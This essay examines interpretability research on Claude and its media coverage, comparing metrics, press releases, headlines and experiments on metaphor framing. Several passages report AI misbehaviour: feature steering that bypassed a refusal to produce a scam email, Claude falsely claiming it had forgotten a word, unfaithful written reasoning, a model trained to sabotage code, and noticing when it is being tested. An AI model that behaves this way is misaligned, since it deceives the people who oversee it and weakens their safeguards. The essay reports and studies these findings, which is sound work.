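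Ameisen and colleagues measured the same method in several other ways, and the results are a good reason not to rely on any one of them. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had a reconstruction error of only 11.5%, yet the replacement model built from it matched the original's next token only half the time, because small errors at each layer build up over the rest of the network. The test was also hard, because it left out tokens that the original model had predicted with more than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

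Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features rather than error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that a researcher can trace back to the prompt without running into an error term. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important part of the graph comes from features. On one example prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which groups features with less manual work, found a similar gap between the two scores on two prompts about capital cities, with averages of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

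Completeness falls as researchers remove nodes from a graph to make it easier to read. For a prompt about an acronym, it was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simple diagrams that appear in blog posts and news articles, because these by design leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that mark a prompt as being about mathematics.

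None of this is quite what most people would mean by understanding a model. Sharkey and colleagues define it as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. A coverage score based on prediction would be the share of new prompts for which researchers correctly wrote down in advance what the model would do. They would have to subtract the cases anyone could predict without looking inside the model, such as a chatbot naming Paris as the capital of France. None of the projects described here reports such a figure for a whole model.

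### The figures from 2026

According to Anthropic's public post, the J-space, the set of activation patterns tied to words that Claude is ready to use, accounts for "less than a tenth" of the model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind the post, reports more precisely that the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations and that the share differed from layer to layer.

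That tenth affects Claude's answers far more than its size suggests. Besides swapping the middle steps of questions, the researchers swapped items they had asked Claude to think of and name, such as a sport. The part of each item's representation inside the J-space typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside the J-space at the same strength did so in 5%. Variance measures how much the numbers move, which can be a poor guide to how much they affect the answer.

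A different approach is to build a model that is easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. Just before it produces words, the model must represent its internal state as a sum of contributions from concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts miss. The researchers trained it with a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. Because the contributions are added together, anyone with the model can calculate exactly how much each one raised or lowered a word's score.

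Madsen and colleagues found that in larger versions, more of each prediction went through the concepts rather than the remainder. This is encouraging, because most interpretability methods get harder to apply as models grow. The loss of ability was also modest. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models built with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But the exact sum covers only the last step. It doesn't show how the earlier layers determine which concepts are used, and the concept module holds just 4% of the parameters.

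| Model and year | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2023 | 0.3% | Neurons whose description scored at least 0.8 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 98.2% | Loss recovered at one layer |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 10% | Training compute for an equally good model |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 35% | Dictionary entries that were ever active in 10 million tokens |
| 18-layer test model, 2025 | 50% | Next tokens on which the copy matched the original |
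| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 | About 25% | Prompts tried that gave satisfying insight |
| Three Claude models, 2026 | 60–80% | Variance rebuilt from English descriptions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | At most 10% | Variance inside the J-space |

Unlike the other figures, the J-space figure measures the size of what researchers studied, not how well they explained it.

### One model, 80% and 5% explained

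In a hypothetical chatbot that answers questions about train fares, the language and general topic of the question account for 80 of the 100 units of variance in the activations, and the route, date and type of ticket account for the other 20. Researchers train an autoencoder that rebuilds the first part perfectly and misses the second entirely. By the formula for variance explained, they have explained $1 - 20/100$, or 80%, of the model.

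The researchers then use their features to predict the fare the chatbot will quote for each of 1,000 new questions. They can tell that a question is in Danish and about trains, but not where the customer is going, so they get only 50 right. By this measure, they have explained 5% of the model.

A rival team's autoencoder rebuilds only the route, date and ticket type. It explains 20% of the variance, compared with the first team's 80%, but the rival team predicts 900 of the 1,000 fares, or 90%, compared with the first team's 5%. A newspaper that compared the first team's 80% with the rival team's 90% would be comparing the share of variance explained with the share of fares predicted.

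Multiplying such figures also makes sense only when one is a share of the other. If half of a town's adults vote and a fifth of those voters choose the Greens, then a tenth of the town's adults voted Green. But multiplying 80% of variance by 5% of fares gives a meaningless 4%, because fares aren't a part of variance. Similarly, multiplying the quarter of prompts that gave insight by a completeness score of 0.80 doesn't show that researchers have explained 20% of Claude. The quarter is the share of prompts that satisfied a team of researchers, and the 0.80 describes the connections in one graph for a smaller model.

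### Which image promises too much?

The opened box is probably the metaphor that most overstates how much of a model has been explained, though ranking the metaphors takes some guesswork about what readers expect from each one. An opened box implies that everything inside is now visible, but measurements of how much has been explained cover only single layers, chosen prompts or lists of parts, and there is no figure for how much of a model's behaviour researchers can predict.

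The MRI comes next. A brain scan covers the whole brain, and Amodei said the AI version would "fully reveal" a model's workings. But OpenAI's autoencoder covered one layer of GPT-4, and circuit tracing usually yields no satisfying insight. The metaphor ranks below the box because many people know that scans can be blurry and that doctors sometimes miss things on them.

The thought-reading metaphor implies a full record of what the model is thinking, but nothing about the rest of its processing. The J-space experiments suggest that a tenth of the variance contains much of what Claude can report, so the record is more complete than that fraction suggests. It still falls well short of a full record, because the lens misses some concepts and the English descriptions are sometimes false. A reader who takes "thoughts" to mean everything that goes on inside the model would have to rank this metaphor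 alongside the MRI.

People know that a microscope shows a tiny area, so they're unlikely to think that researchers have looked at the whole model. But they probably expect to see everything in that area, and a pruned graph with a completeness of 0.70 leaves out a good part of the computation behind a single word.

Of the three metaphors, biology least overstates how much of a model has been explained, and it may not overstate it at all. Lindsey and colleagues write that their discoveries cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and naturalists returning from a first trip to a rainforest could say the same about the life there.

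### When a small share is enough

A defender of the more ambitious images could reply that nobody needs to explain a whole model to answer one question about it. This is often true. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form, $m$, and scored a circuit $C$ by how much of that preference survived when they set the other neurons to their average values:

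$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average value. The formula has the same form as the one for loss recovered, but applies to a single skill. About 200 neurons, out of hundreds of thousands, were enough for a nearly perfect score, even on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the noun nearest the next verb is not its subject.

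They also ran the test in reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared. They call this score completeness, and a perfect circuit gets 0. In Ameisen and colleagues' work, a perfect graph has a completeness of 1, so a score of 0.1 would be good by the first definition and very poor by the second.

Partial coverage works best for showing that something is present in a model, such as a mechanism for verb agreement or the Texas step in the Dallas example. Ruling something out requires searching nearly all of the model, because it could be in any part that hasn't been examined. Questions about hidden goals usually require this more complete search. Lindsey and colleagues say their own method might catch a problem by luck, but they think it would very likely miss the computation that matters for safety, so a search that finds nothing should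 make people only slightly less worried about a model.

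## From paper to headline: Golden Gate Claude and later cases

Researchers usually state the limits of their work in their papers, but most people learn about the results from a news article, or only from its headline. Between the paper and the article, the company or university normally explains the work to the public in a post or press release. At each step, a writer can leave out a limit or make the results sound more certain.

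### Where exaggeration starts

The best evidence on where this happens comes from health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. Using the journal articles as the baseline, they looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the article did, turning a correlation into a cause, and applying a result from animals or cells to people. For example, if a study found only that stressed people drink more wine, a press release saying that wine causes stress would count as exaggerated.

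| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press releases. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, and press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so the link is probably at least partly causal.

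Exaggerating also brought little obvious benefit. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

There seems to be no comparable count for news about AI, but readers can apply the same method to individual cases. They can compare the public account with the research paper and check for changes in how certain the claims are, how much of the model they cover, and how they use mental words such as "mind" and "thinks". One difference is that in the cases below the same company wrote both the paper and the public post.

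### Turning up the bridge

Golden Gate Claude, the best-known demonstration in interpretability, came out of the May 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had a feature whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The feature was also active on mentions of the bridge in Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

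To test whether the feature affected what the model wrote, the researchers held it at ten times the highest activation they had recorded. If $f$ is the feature's normal activation, $d$ is its direction and $c$ is the value at which the researchers hold it, the model's activation vector changes from $h$ to

$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d.$$

Suppose the highest recorded activation was 8, so $c$ is 80. On a question about pasta, the feature's normal activation is 0, so the researchers add 80 units of the bridge direction. On a passage about the bridge, the activation might already be 8, so they add 72. In both cases, the later layers receive a far stronger bridge signal than any text in the sample had produced, which makes words connected with the bridge more likely.

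When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it was an AI and had none. With the feature turned up, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's post *Golden Gate Claude*, which opened the demonstration to the public, gives other examples. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

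This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour. The researchers chose the label by looking at what activates the feature, then tested it on prompts where the feature is normally inactive. The label correctly predicted what the replies would be about. The test is weaker evidence about how Claude normally works, because ordinary text never activated the feature nearly that strongly, and the feature may have a quite different effect at its usual levels.

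The demonstration also doesn't show that anyone understands the model. Anthropic acknowledged that finding the features doesn't tell researchers how the model uses them. The list of features was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

The researchers' tests gave mixed evidence on whether such features can make a model safer. In one test, they asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have done so. When they turned up a feature related to inner conflict, it said it still remembered the word. But when they turned up a feature for scam emails, Claude wrote one, which it would normally refuse to do, so the same technique can also remove a safeguard.

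Monitoring a model for deception would also require a feature that is active whenever the model deceives. The researchers found it hard to measure how often a feature is inactive when the thing it is named after is present. They wrote that their work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety.

### "Mapping the mind"

The paper's subtitle is "Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet". Anthropic called its public post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. The researchers describe their work as "very preliminary", whereas Anthropic begins the post with "a significant advance" and promises "the first ever detailed look" inside a large language model in commercial use.

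The post describes its coverage more cautiously, calling the result a "rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states halfway through its computation. Only in the closing paragraphs does it add that the features are a small subset of the concepts the model has learned, and that finding all of them with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model did.

Two days later, in the post about the demonstration, Anthropic called the method a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise in that it altered one direction by a set amount, but its effects were broad, and the model mentioned the bridge in reply to nearly everything. "Surgical" could easily lead readers to think that developers can now remove one fault from a model and leave the rest alone. On safety, Anthropic expressed only the hope that further research could help.

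The headline of Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) makes a broader claim than the article itself. The article reports that researchers had mapped "portions of the 'mind'" of a model, and that AI "might some day" be much easier to understand and control. The headline omits "portions" and replaces "mind", which the article puts in quotation marks, with "brain", which has none.

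| Stage | Certainty | Coverage | Mental vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | "Very preliminary" | One layer, with features for about 60% of London boroughs | None in the title, some in the text |
| Company post | "A significant advance" | "Rough conceptual map", a small subset of concepts | "Mind" in the title |
| Axios article | Easier to understand "some day" | "Portions" | "Mind", in quotation marks |
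| Axios headline | An accomplished fact | No limit | "Brain", without quotation marks |

Other writers described the map more favorably than Anthropic had. Crouse (2024), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Research Reveals More About How LLMs Affect Security and Bias*, called it "remarkably detailed", while Anthropic had called it "rough". Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024), which compared the method to a CAT scan, probably overstated the work most. Auditing is a practical safety use, and the researchers had specifically written that they had not demonstrated one.

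Several outlets were more restrained. Kevin Roose's New York Times article ran in an Indian newspaper as *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*. The headline describes a small step, and the line below it attributes the claim to Anthropic, which "claims to have found clues". Deccan Herald used almost the same headline. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* also reported that Anthropic's researchers "claim" to have had a breakthrough. Perrigo (2024), in the Time article *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, was more enthusiastic but still hedged. The rest of the headline was "A New Discovery Could Change That", and the article described a breakthrough "toward solving this problem".

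The most psychological headline was VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. The experiment showed what Claude wrote, not what, if anything, it believed. Templeton and colleagues had already used nearly the same words about another experiment. When they turned up a feature for addition on code that didn't add anything, they wrote that the model was "tricked" into believing it had been asked to add. Anthropic's post described the bridge version of Claude as having an "identity crisis" and being "effectively obsessed". As with the exaggeration in health news, much of the mental vocabulary was in the source material before journalists reported on it.

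### Planning a rhyme, March 2025

Ten months later, Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers included evidence that Claude plans its rhymes, though Lindsey and colleagues found it in only about half of the poems they examined. News coverage presented this planning as a general habit. In Fortune's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, Kahn (2025) wrote that when someone asks Claude for a poem, it finds the rhyming words it wants and works backwards from them. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* stated that Claude "thinks ahead to make it rhyme".

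The full headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* added that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". "Secretly" wrongly suggests that Claude was hiding something, when it had only picked a rhyme without writing down its choice, as a poet might. The article itself quotes Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, as saying that inside the model "it's just a bunch of numbers".

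The word "lies" is a similar case. As Kahn describes the experiment, the researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint and compared its written steps with what their tools found inside the model. Kahn concludes that Claude can lie about its reasoning to please a user. The comparison shows that the written steps didn't match the computation, but lying also requires an intention to deceive. Batson was more careful in the same article. He said only that the team's techniques had found no evidence of a calculation Claude claimed to have done on an easier problem.

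Kahn's main comparison was with functional MRI. It gives readers a reasonable first idea of the method but misleads them about its limits. They will probably imagine a blurry picture of a whole brain, whereas circuit tracing gives a detailed picture of part of what happens on one prompt. The comparison also leaves out interventions, which are the method's main advantage.

The article did include the most important limits in its last paragraphs. The method only approximates what happens in Claude, can miss neurons that matter, doesn't capture attention, and takes an expert several hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. The article omitted that the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The limits also came after many confident statements, including that the team had resolved key questions about Claude "and probably most other LLMs",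 although the researchers had applied the method in detail to one model.

IBM's article went much further, saying that researchers were watching Claude's processes "unfold in real time". Claude answers a short prompt in seconds, but the researchers needed hours to work out part of how it had done so.

Kahn also quoted Batson's forecast that within a year or two, researchers would know more about how these models think than about how people do, "because we can just do all the experiments we want". Jonas and Kording could also do all the experiments they wanted on their microchip, but that wasn't enough for them to understand it. It would also be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true, because there is no common measure of how well researchers understand people and models.

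Headlines have repeatedly announced the opening of the black box. Anthropic offered its "first ever detailed look" in 2024, and Fortune reported a breakthrough in opening the box in 2025. The headline of Pastor's *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box* ended with "Until Now". Cammarata's essay followed in October 2026. "A little less mysterious" would have been accurate in every case. The New Yorker took the opposite approach with the headline *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*, although the article describes interpretability researchers as cartographers who have begun to map the terrain.

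### The J-space, July 2026

The research paper on the J-space, the set of activation patterns for words Claude is ready to use, already used mental vocabulary. Its title refers to a "global workspace", a term from the study of consciousness, and Axios reports in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. In its public post, Anthropic wrote that a J-space pattern means Claude has a word "on its mind" and that the method can catch Claude "privately noticing" that it is being tested.

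Anthropic also made a promotional video, which Axios quotes at some length, that returned to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers told Claude to think about the bridge while copying out an unrelated sentence, and "bridge" and "California" appeared in the J-space. Claude was doing both things they had asked. But according to the video, Claude was busy copying while "behind the scenes its J-Space told a different story", which makes it sound as if the researchers had caught Claude daydreaming or hiding something.

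Axios wrote in its headline that Claude had "carved out its own space to ponder". The headline of Martindale's (2026) Tom's Hardware article, *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, also stated that researchers had observed a global workspace in models. Anthropic's post contains a caveat relevant to these claims and the video's.

| Public wording | Caveat in Anthropic's post |
|---|---|
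| "Its own space to ponder" (Axios) | The experiments "don't show Claude can have experiences" |
| "Can read Claude's 'thoughts'" (Martindale) | The method is imperfect and finds only concepts that are a single token |
| "Observed to have a global workspace" (Martindale) | The method "only approximately captures" the workspace, which differs from the brain's in several ways |
| "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us" (Anthropic's video) | Many mysteries remain about how the J-space works |

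Both headlines attribute the main claim to Anthropic with the word "says", and Martindale's puts "thoughts" in quotation marks. These small cautions help the reader, and Axios's 2024 headline about the brain had neither. "Carved out" is a weaker choice because it suggests that Claude made the space on purpose. Martindale's "observed" also makes the workspace sound established, although Butlin and colleagues, whom Anthropic had invited to comment, doubted that the J-space was a workspace.

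Axios put the most important caveat, that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, in its second paragraph. It covered the tool's limits less well. It repeated Anthropic's example of the model trained to sabotage code, but didn't mention the complication that the suspicious words were there before the cheating. Anthropic had left that out of its own post, so a journalist working from the post could not have known about it.

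Anthropic linked to invited commentaries at the end of the post, so journalists could find informed criticism, including Nanda's only partly successful replication, without contacting anyone. Axios's quotes about what the J-space reveals come from Anthropic.

### When the article corrects the headline

An article's text may not fully correct what its headline leaves out. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people articles with headlines that were misleading without being false, for example because they emphasised a secondary detail. The headlines affected what readers remembered, inferred and intended to do.

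StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), which quotes a New Yorker account of the research, reports that the effects depended on the kind of article. A misleading headline on a factual article made it harder to remember details that didn't fit. When the headline was about a falling burglary rate, readers remembered the fall better than the opposite trend elsewhere in the article. Their inferences remained sound, apparently because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to notice and correct. With opinion pieces, where the mismatch was subtler, readers' inferences suffered too.

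In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues gave readers a story with a photograph of one person and a headline about another. The headline still affected what readers thought of the face in the photograph. The researchers suggest that a headline steers people towards one interpretation from the start, and that people then struggle to update their memory when the text contradicts it. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* relates this to the "advance organizer effect", in which the material people see first shapes how they take in the rest.

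None of these articles were about AI, so applying the results here takes some guesswork. A reader who sees "breakthrough" in Fortune might well notice the list of drawbacks at the end and adjust. Readers seem more likely to miss a small difference like the omission of "portions" from Axios's 2024 headline. People who see only the headline in a news feed don't have the article's text to correct it.

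### Would more caution cost coverage?

If much of the exaggeration starts with the institution that did the research, the institution can also reduce it. Press officers may worry that journalists will ignore a cautious release. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this in a randomised trial with nine British press offices. The offices sent the researchers 312 health press releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of four groups:

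- In one group, they suggested changes to make the headline and main claims match the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation.
- In another, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could establish a cause.
- In a third, they suggested both.
- In the control group, they suggested only an irrelevant change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage".

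Press officers could accept or reject the suggestions. The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news stories without knowing which group each release had been in.

News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had tried to align the release with it, compared with 52% when they had not. The difference was small partly because many control releases were already cautious and some press officers rejected the researchers' suggestions. When the researchers instead compared releases by their content, headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases for aligned releases and 32% for the others. That comparison was not randomised, so more careful press offices may simply have attracted more careful journalists. The true effect of a cautious release is probably between the 4-point and 28-point differences found in the two comparisons.

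Caution did not seem to put journalists off. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases led to news coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims. Explicit statements about causes appeared in 20% of news stories when the release contained one, and in none when it didn't. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that press releases have since become more careful.

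A technology company has a commercial interest in excitement that a university press office may not share, and changing a claim to "may increase cancer risk" is easier than finding another word for "thoughts". But the trial suggests that a company could put its caveats earlier without losing coverage. Adams and colleagues put theirs at the earliest point where they fitted. Anthropic also put its J-space caveat about consciousness early, in the post's introduction, and Axios repeated it in its second paragraph. The caveat about single tokens came near the end of the post, and Axios didn't mention it.

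## Do these metaphors change what people believe? The experiments

A misleading headline about reading Claude's thoughts does little harm if readers discount it. To find out whether a metaphor changes beliefs, researchers have to give similar groups of people texts that differ in little but the metaphor, then compare their answers. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

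Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, began by asking 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on a city. Those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while those who imagined the beast wanted to catch it, then cage or kill it. If readers reason from metaphors, calling crime a virus should lead them to favour social reform, such as better schools, and calling it a beast should lead them to favour police and prisons.

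In the first main experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city and lurking in its neighbourhoods, and the rest read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement and reform.

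Four further experiments, which Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran online, changed where the metaphor appeared or what people had to do.

| Experiment | Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | Answers counted | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First sentence, with matching verbs in the text | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | First sentence, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
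| 3 | A separate task before reading | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | First sentence, one word | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | Last sentence, one word | 172 | 31% | 36% |

In the third experiment, people only had to give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version without either word. This made no difference, so the word apparently has to describe crime to have an effect. In the last two experiments, people chose which part of Addison's problem to investigate, such as its schools or its prisons. The metaphor affected this choice when it came first but not when it came last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what follows. That would make a headline more influential than a closing remark, though the evidence comes from groups of fewer than 100 people.

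When the students in the first experiment underlined the part of the text that had influenced them most, only 3% chose the metaphor, and most chose the crime statistics.

These experiments compared two metaphors but didn't compare either with plain wording. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that said "Crime is a problem". They also suspected that other phrases in the text, such as "defense systems have weakened", were adding to the metaphor's effect, so they wrote versions without those phrases. They took their task from a later study, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own.

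Steen and colleagues ran the experiment with 253 Dutch people and then with three groups of 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases. In the largest, they scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average was 1.05 for the "beast" version, 1.09 for the "virus" version and 1.10 for the "problem" version. In the two experiments that asked for opinions before and after reading, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. The first three experiments had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth much larger.

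Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They objected mainly to counting one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, as enforcement, which both teams had done. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform in the relevant part of Steen's largest experiment and in a new experiment of their own with 526 people. With this change, people who had read "beast" were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement in each experiment.

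The result depends heavily on that recount. With neighbourhood watch still counted as enforcement, the virus metaphor seemed to make people slightly keener on enforcement in the combined data. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a reason for the change, but an effect that reverses when one option moves to another category isn't very secure. Their last experiment is more convincing because it avoided this problem by offering 521 people only two policies, street patrols and education reform. Of those given "beast", 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those given "virus", a difference that just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

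So the metaphor probably has an effect, but a much smaller one than the 18 points in the first experiment. The original paper described the effect as larger than the difference of opinion between Democrats and Republicans, and Boroditsky told a radio interviewer it was "twice as strong", according to the transcript of WNYC Studios' *Does Metaphorical Framing Really Work*. But in the 2015 experiment with two policies, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, so the gap between the parties was almost three times the gap between the metaphors.

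### The size of effect to expect

Psychologists usually report such effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the answers:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{metaphor}} - \bar{x}_{\text{plain}}}{s}.$$

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants and found an average effect size of $d$ = 0.11. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, a metaphor with this effect would move the mean answer by about a tenth of a point.

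The average covers two different kinds of study. In 55 of them, researchers changed individual words, for example by writing that politicians "fight" or "attack", and the average effect was only 0.04. In the other 36, a metaphor organised the whole message, as when a news report treats an election as a race and concentrates on who is ahead, and the average effect was 0.22. Some of that larger effect may have little to do with metaphor, because a report about who is ahead also gives readers different information from a report about policies. The average for whole messages was lower, at 0.11, when the topic was science or education.

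Both kinds occur in writing about interpretability. A news story that uses "microscope" once and then describes the method in plain terms resembles the texts used in the studies of single words. Amodei builds an argument around the metaphor in his essay, where developers scan a model, treat it and scan it again.

Changing words had almost no effect on attitudes, such as support for a policy ($d$ = 0.03), but a larger effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem ($d$ = 0.27). The estimate for beliefs comes from just 16 studies, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.48. It is still the most relevant estimate here, because the main worry about "MRI" or "reading thoughts" is that people will believe something false about the research.

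All these averages may be too high. Studies in journals found an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and other work, which suggests that researchers have more trouble publishing weak results. An earlier review, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found a similarly small average correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a single new metaphor came early in a message about something the audience already knew well. Interpretability headlines meet most of these conditions, but not the last, because few readers know much about neural networks.

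Small effects require large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the usual significance threshold, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. That means about 1,300 per group for an effect of 0.11, and nearly 10,000 for an effect of 0.04. Most experiments on wording about AI have been far smaller, so when they find no difference, they usually can't rule out one of the size that metaphors typically produce.

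### Names, descriptions and trust

People react to what a system is called when they know little else about it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested ten terms for software that makes or supports decisions, including "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In the first study, 397 people rated properties such as how complex the system was and how far people could control it, based on the term alone. In the second, 622 people read short stories in which a system did a manager's job, such as hiring staff or setting schedules. The term affected perceived complexity and evaluations such as trust.

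Langer and colleagues point out that a term matters more when people have no other information. A longer description gives them something else to judge by, so its wording may have less influence. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, in either human-like or plainer language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions. The combination of product type and type of human-like wording seemed to matter more. One of the researchers was Emily M. Bender, a prominent critic of human-like language about AI, so the result is hard to attribute to a wish to defend such language.

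Other researchers have looked at what happens when people go on to use the system. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a trip with a chatbot. They told some participants that it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", told others that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and gave a control group no metaphor. Each participant was really talking to one of five customer-support workers, who didn't know which description the participant had seen, so the quality of the help was about the same in every group.

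Before the conversation, the 140 participants in this first study expected the competent-sounding chatbots to be more usable, rating them 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.4 for the toddler and the teenager. Afterwards the order reversed, with 3.6 for the competent-sounding chatbots and 4.0 for the others. Participants were also more willing to keep using the toddler or the teenager, at 4.3 against 3.4, an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. This is much larger than the average effect for political metaphors.

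Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against what they expected. In another of their studies, people were more interested in trying a chatbot when its metaphor suggested competence. An impressive metaphor may therefore attract users and then disappoint them.

Few people who read that Anthropic has built a microscope for AI will ever use an attribution graph and discover its limits. In Khadpe's experiment, people's expectations lasted only until they had something to compare them with, so newspaper readers may keep theirs for much longer.

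### Who gets the credit and the blame

Gebru and Bender argue that phrases like "rogue model" help companies avoid responsibility. An experiment on AI art is relevant to part of this claim. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, after publicity crediting an artificial intelligence with creating it. The money went to the art collective that selected and printed the image, and none went to the people who wrote the software.

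Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote two accounts of a similar case for *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, one in which an artist used AI as a tool and one in which the AI was itself an artist. Some participants read that the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and others that it broke copyright law and led to a fine. The study had about 320 participants, judging by the statistics reported.

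People who read about the AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The differences were around 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When dividing up the money or the fine, they again assigned a smaller share to the human artist and a larger one to the technologist. The paper overstates the evidence for the result on the AI's responsibility, giving a p-value of 0.0004 when the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.005.

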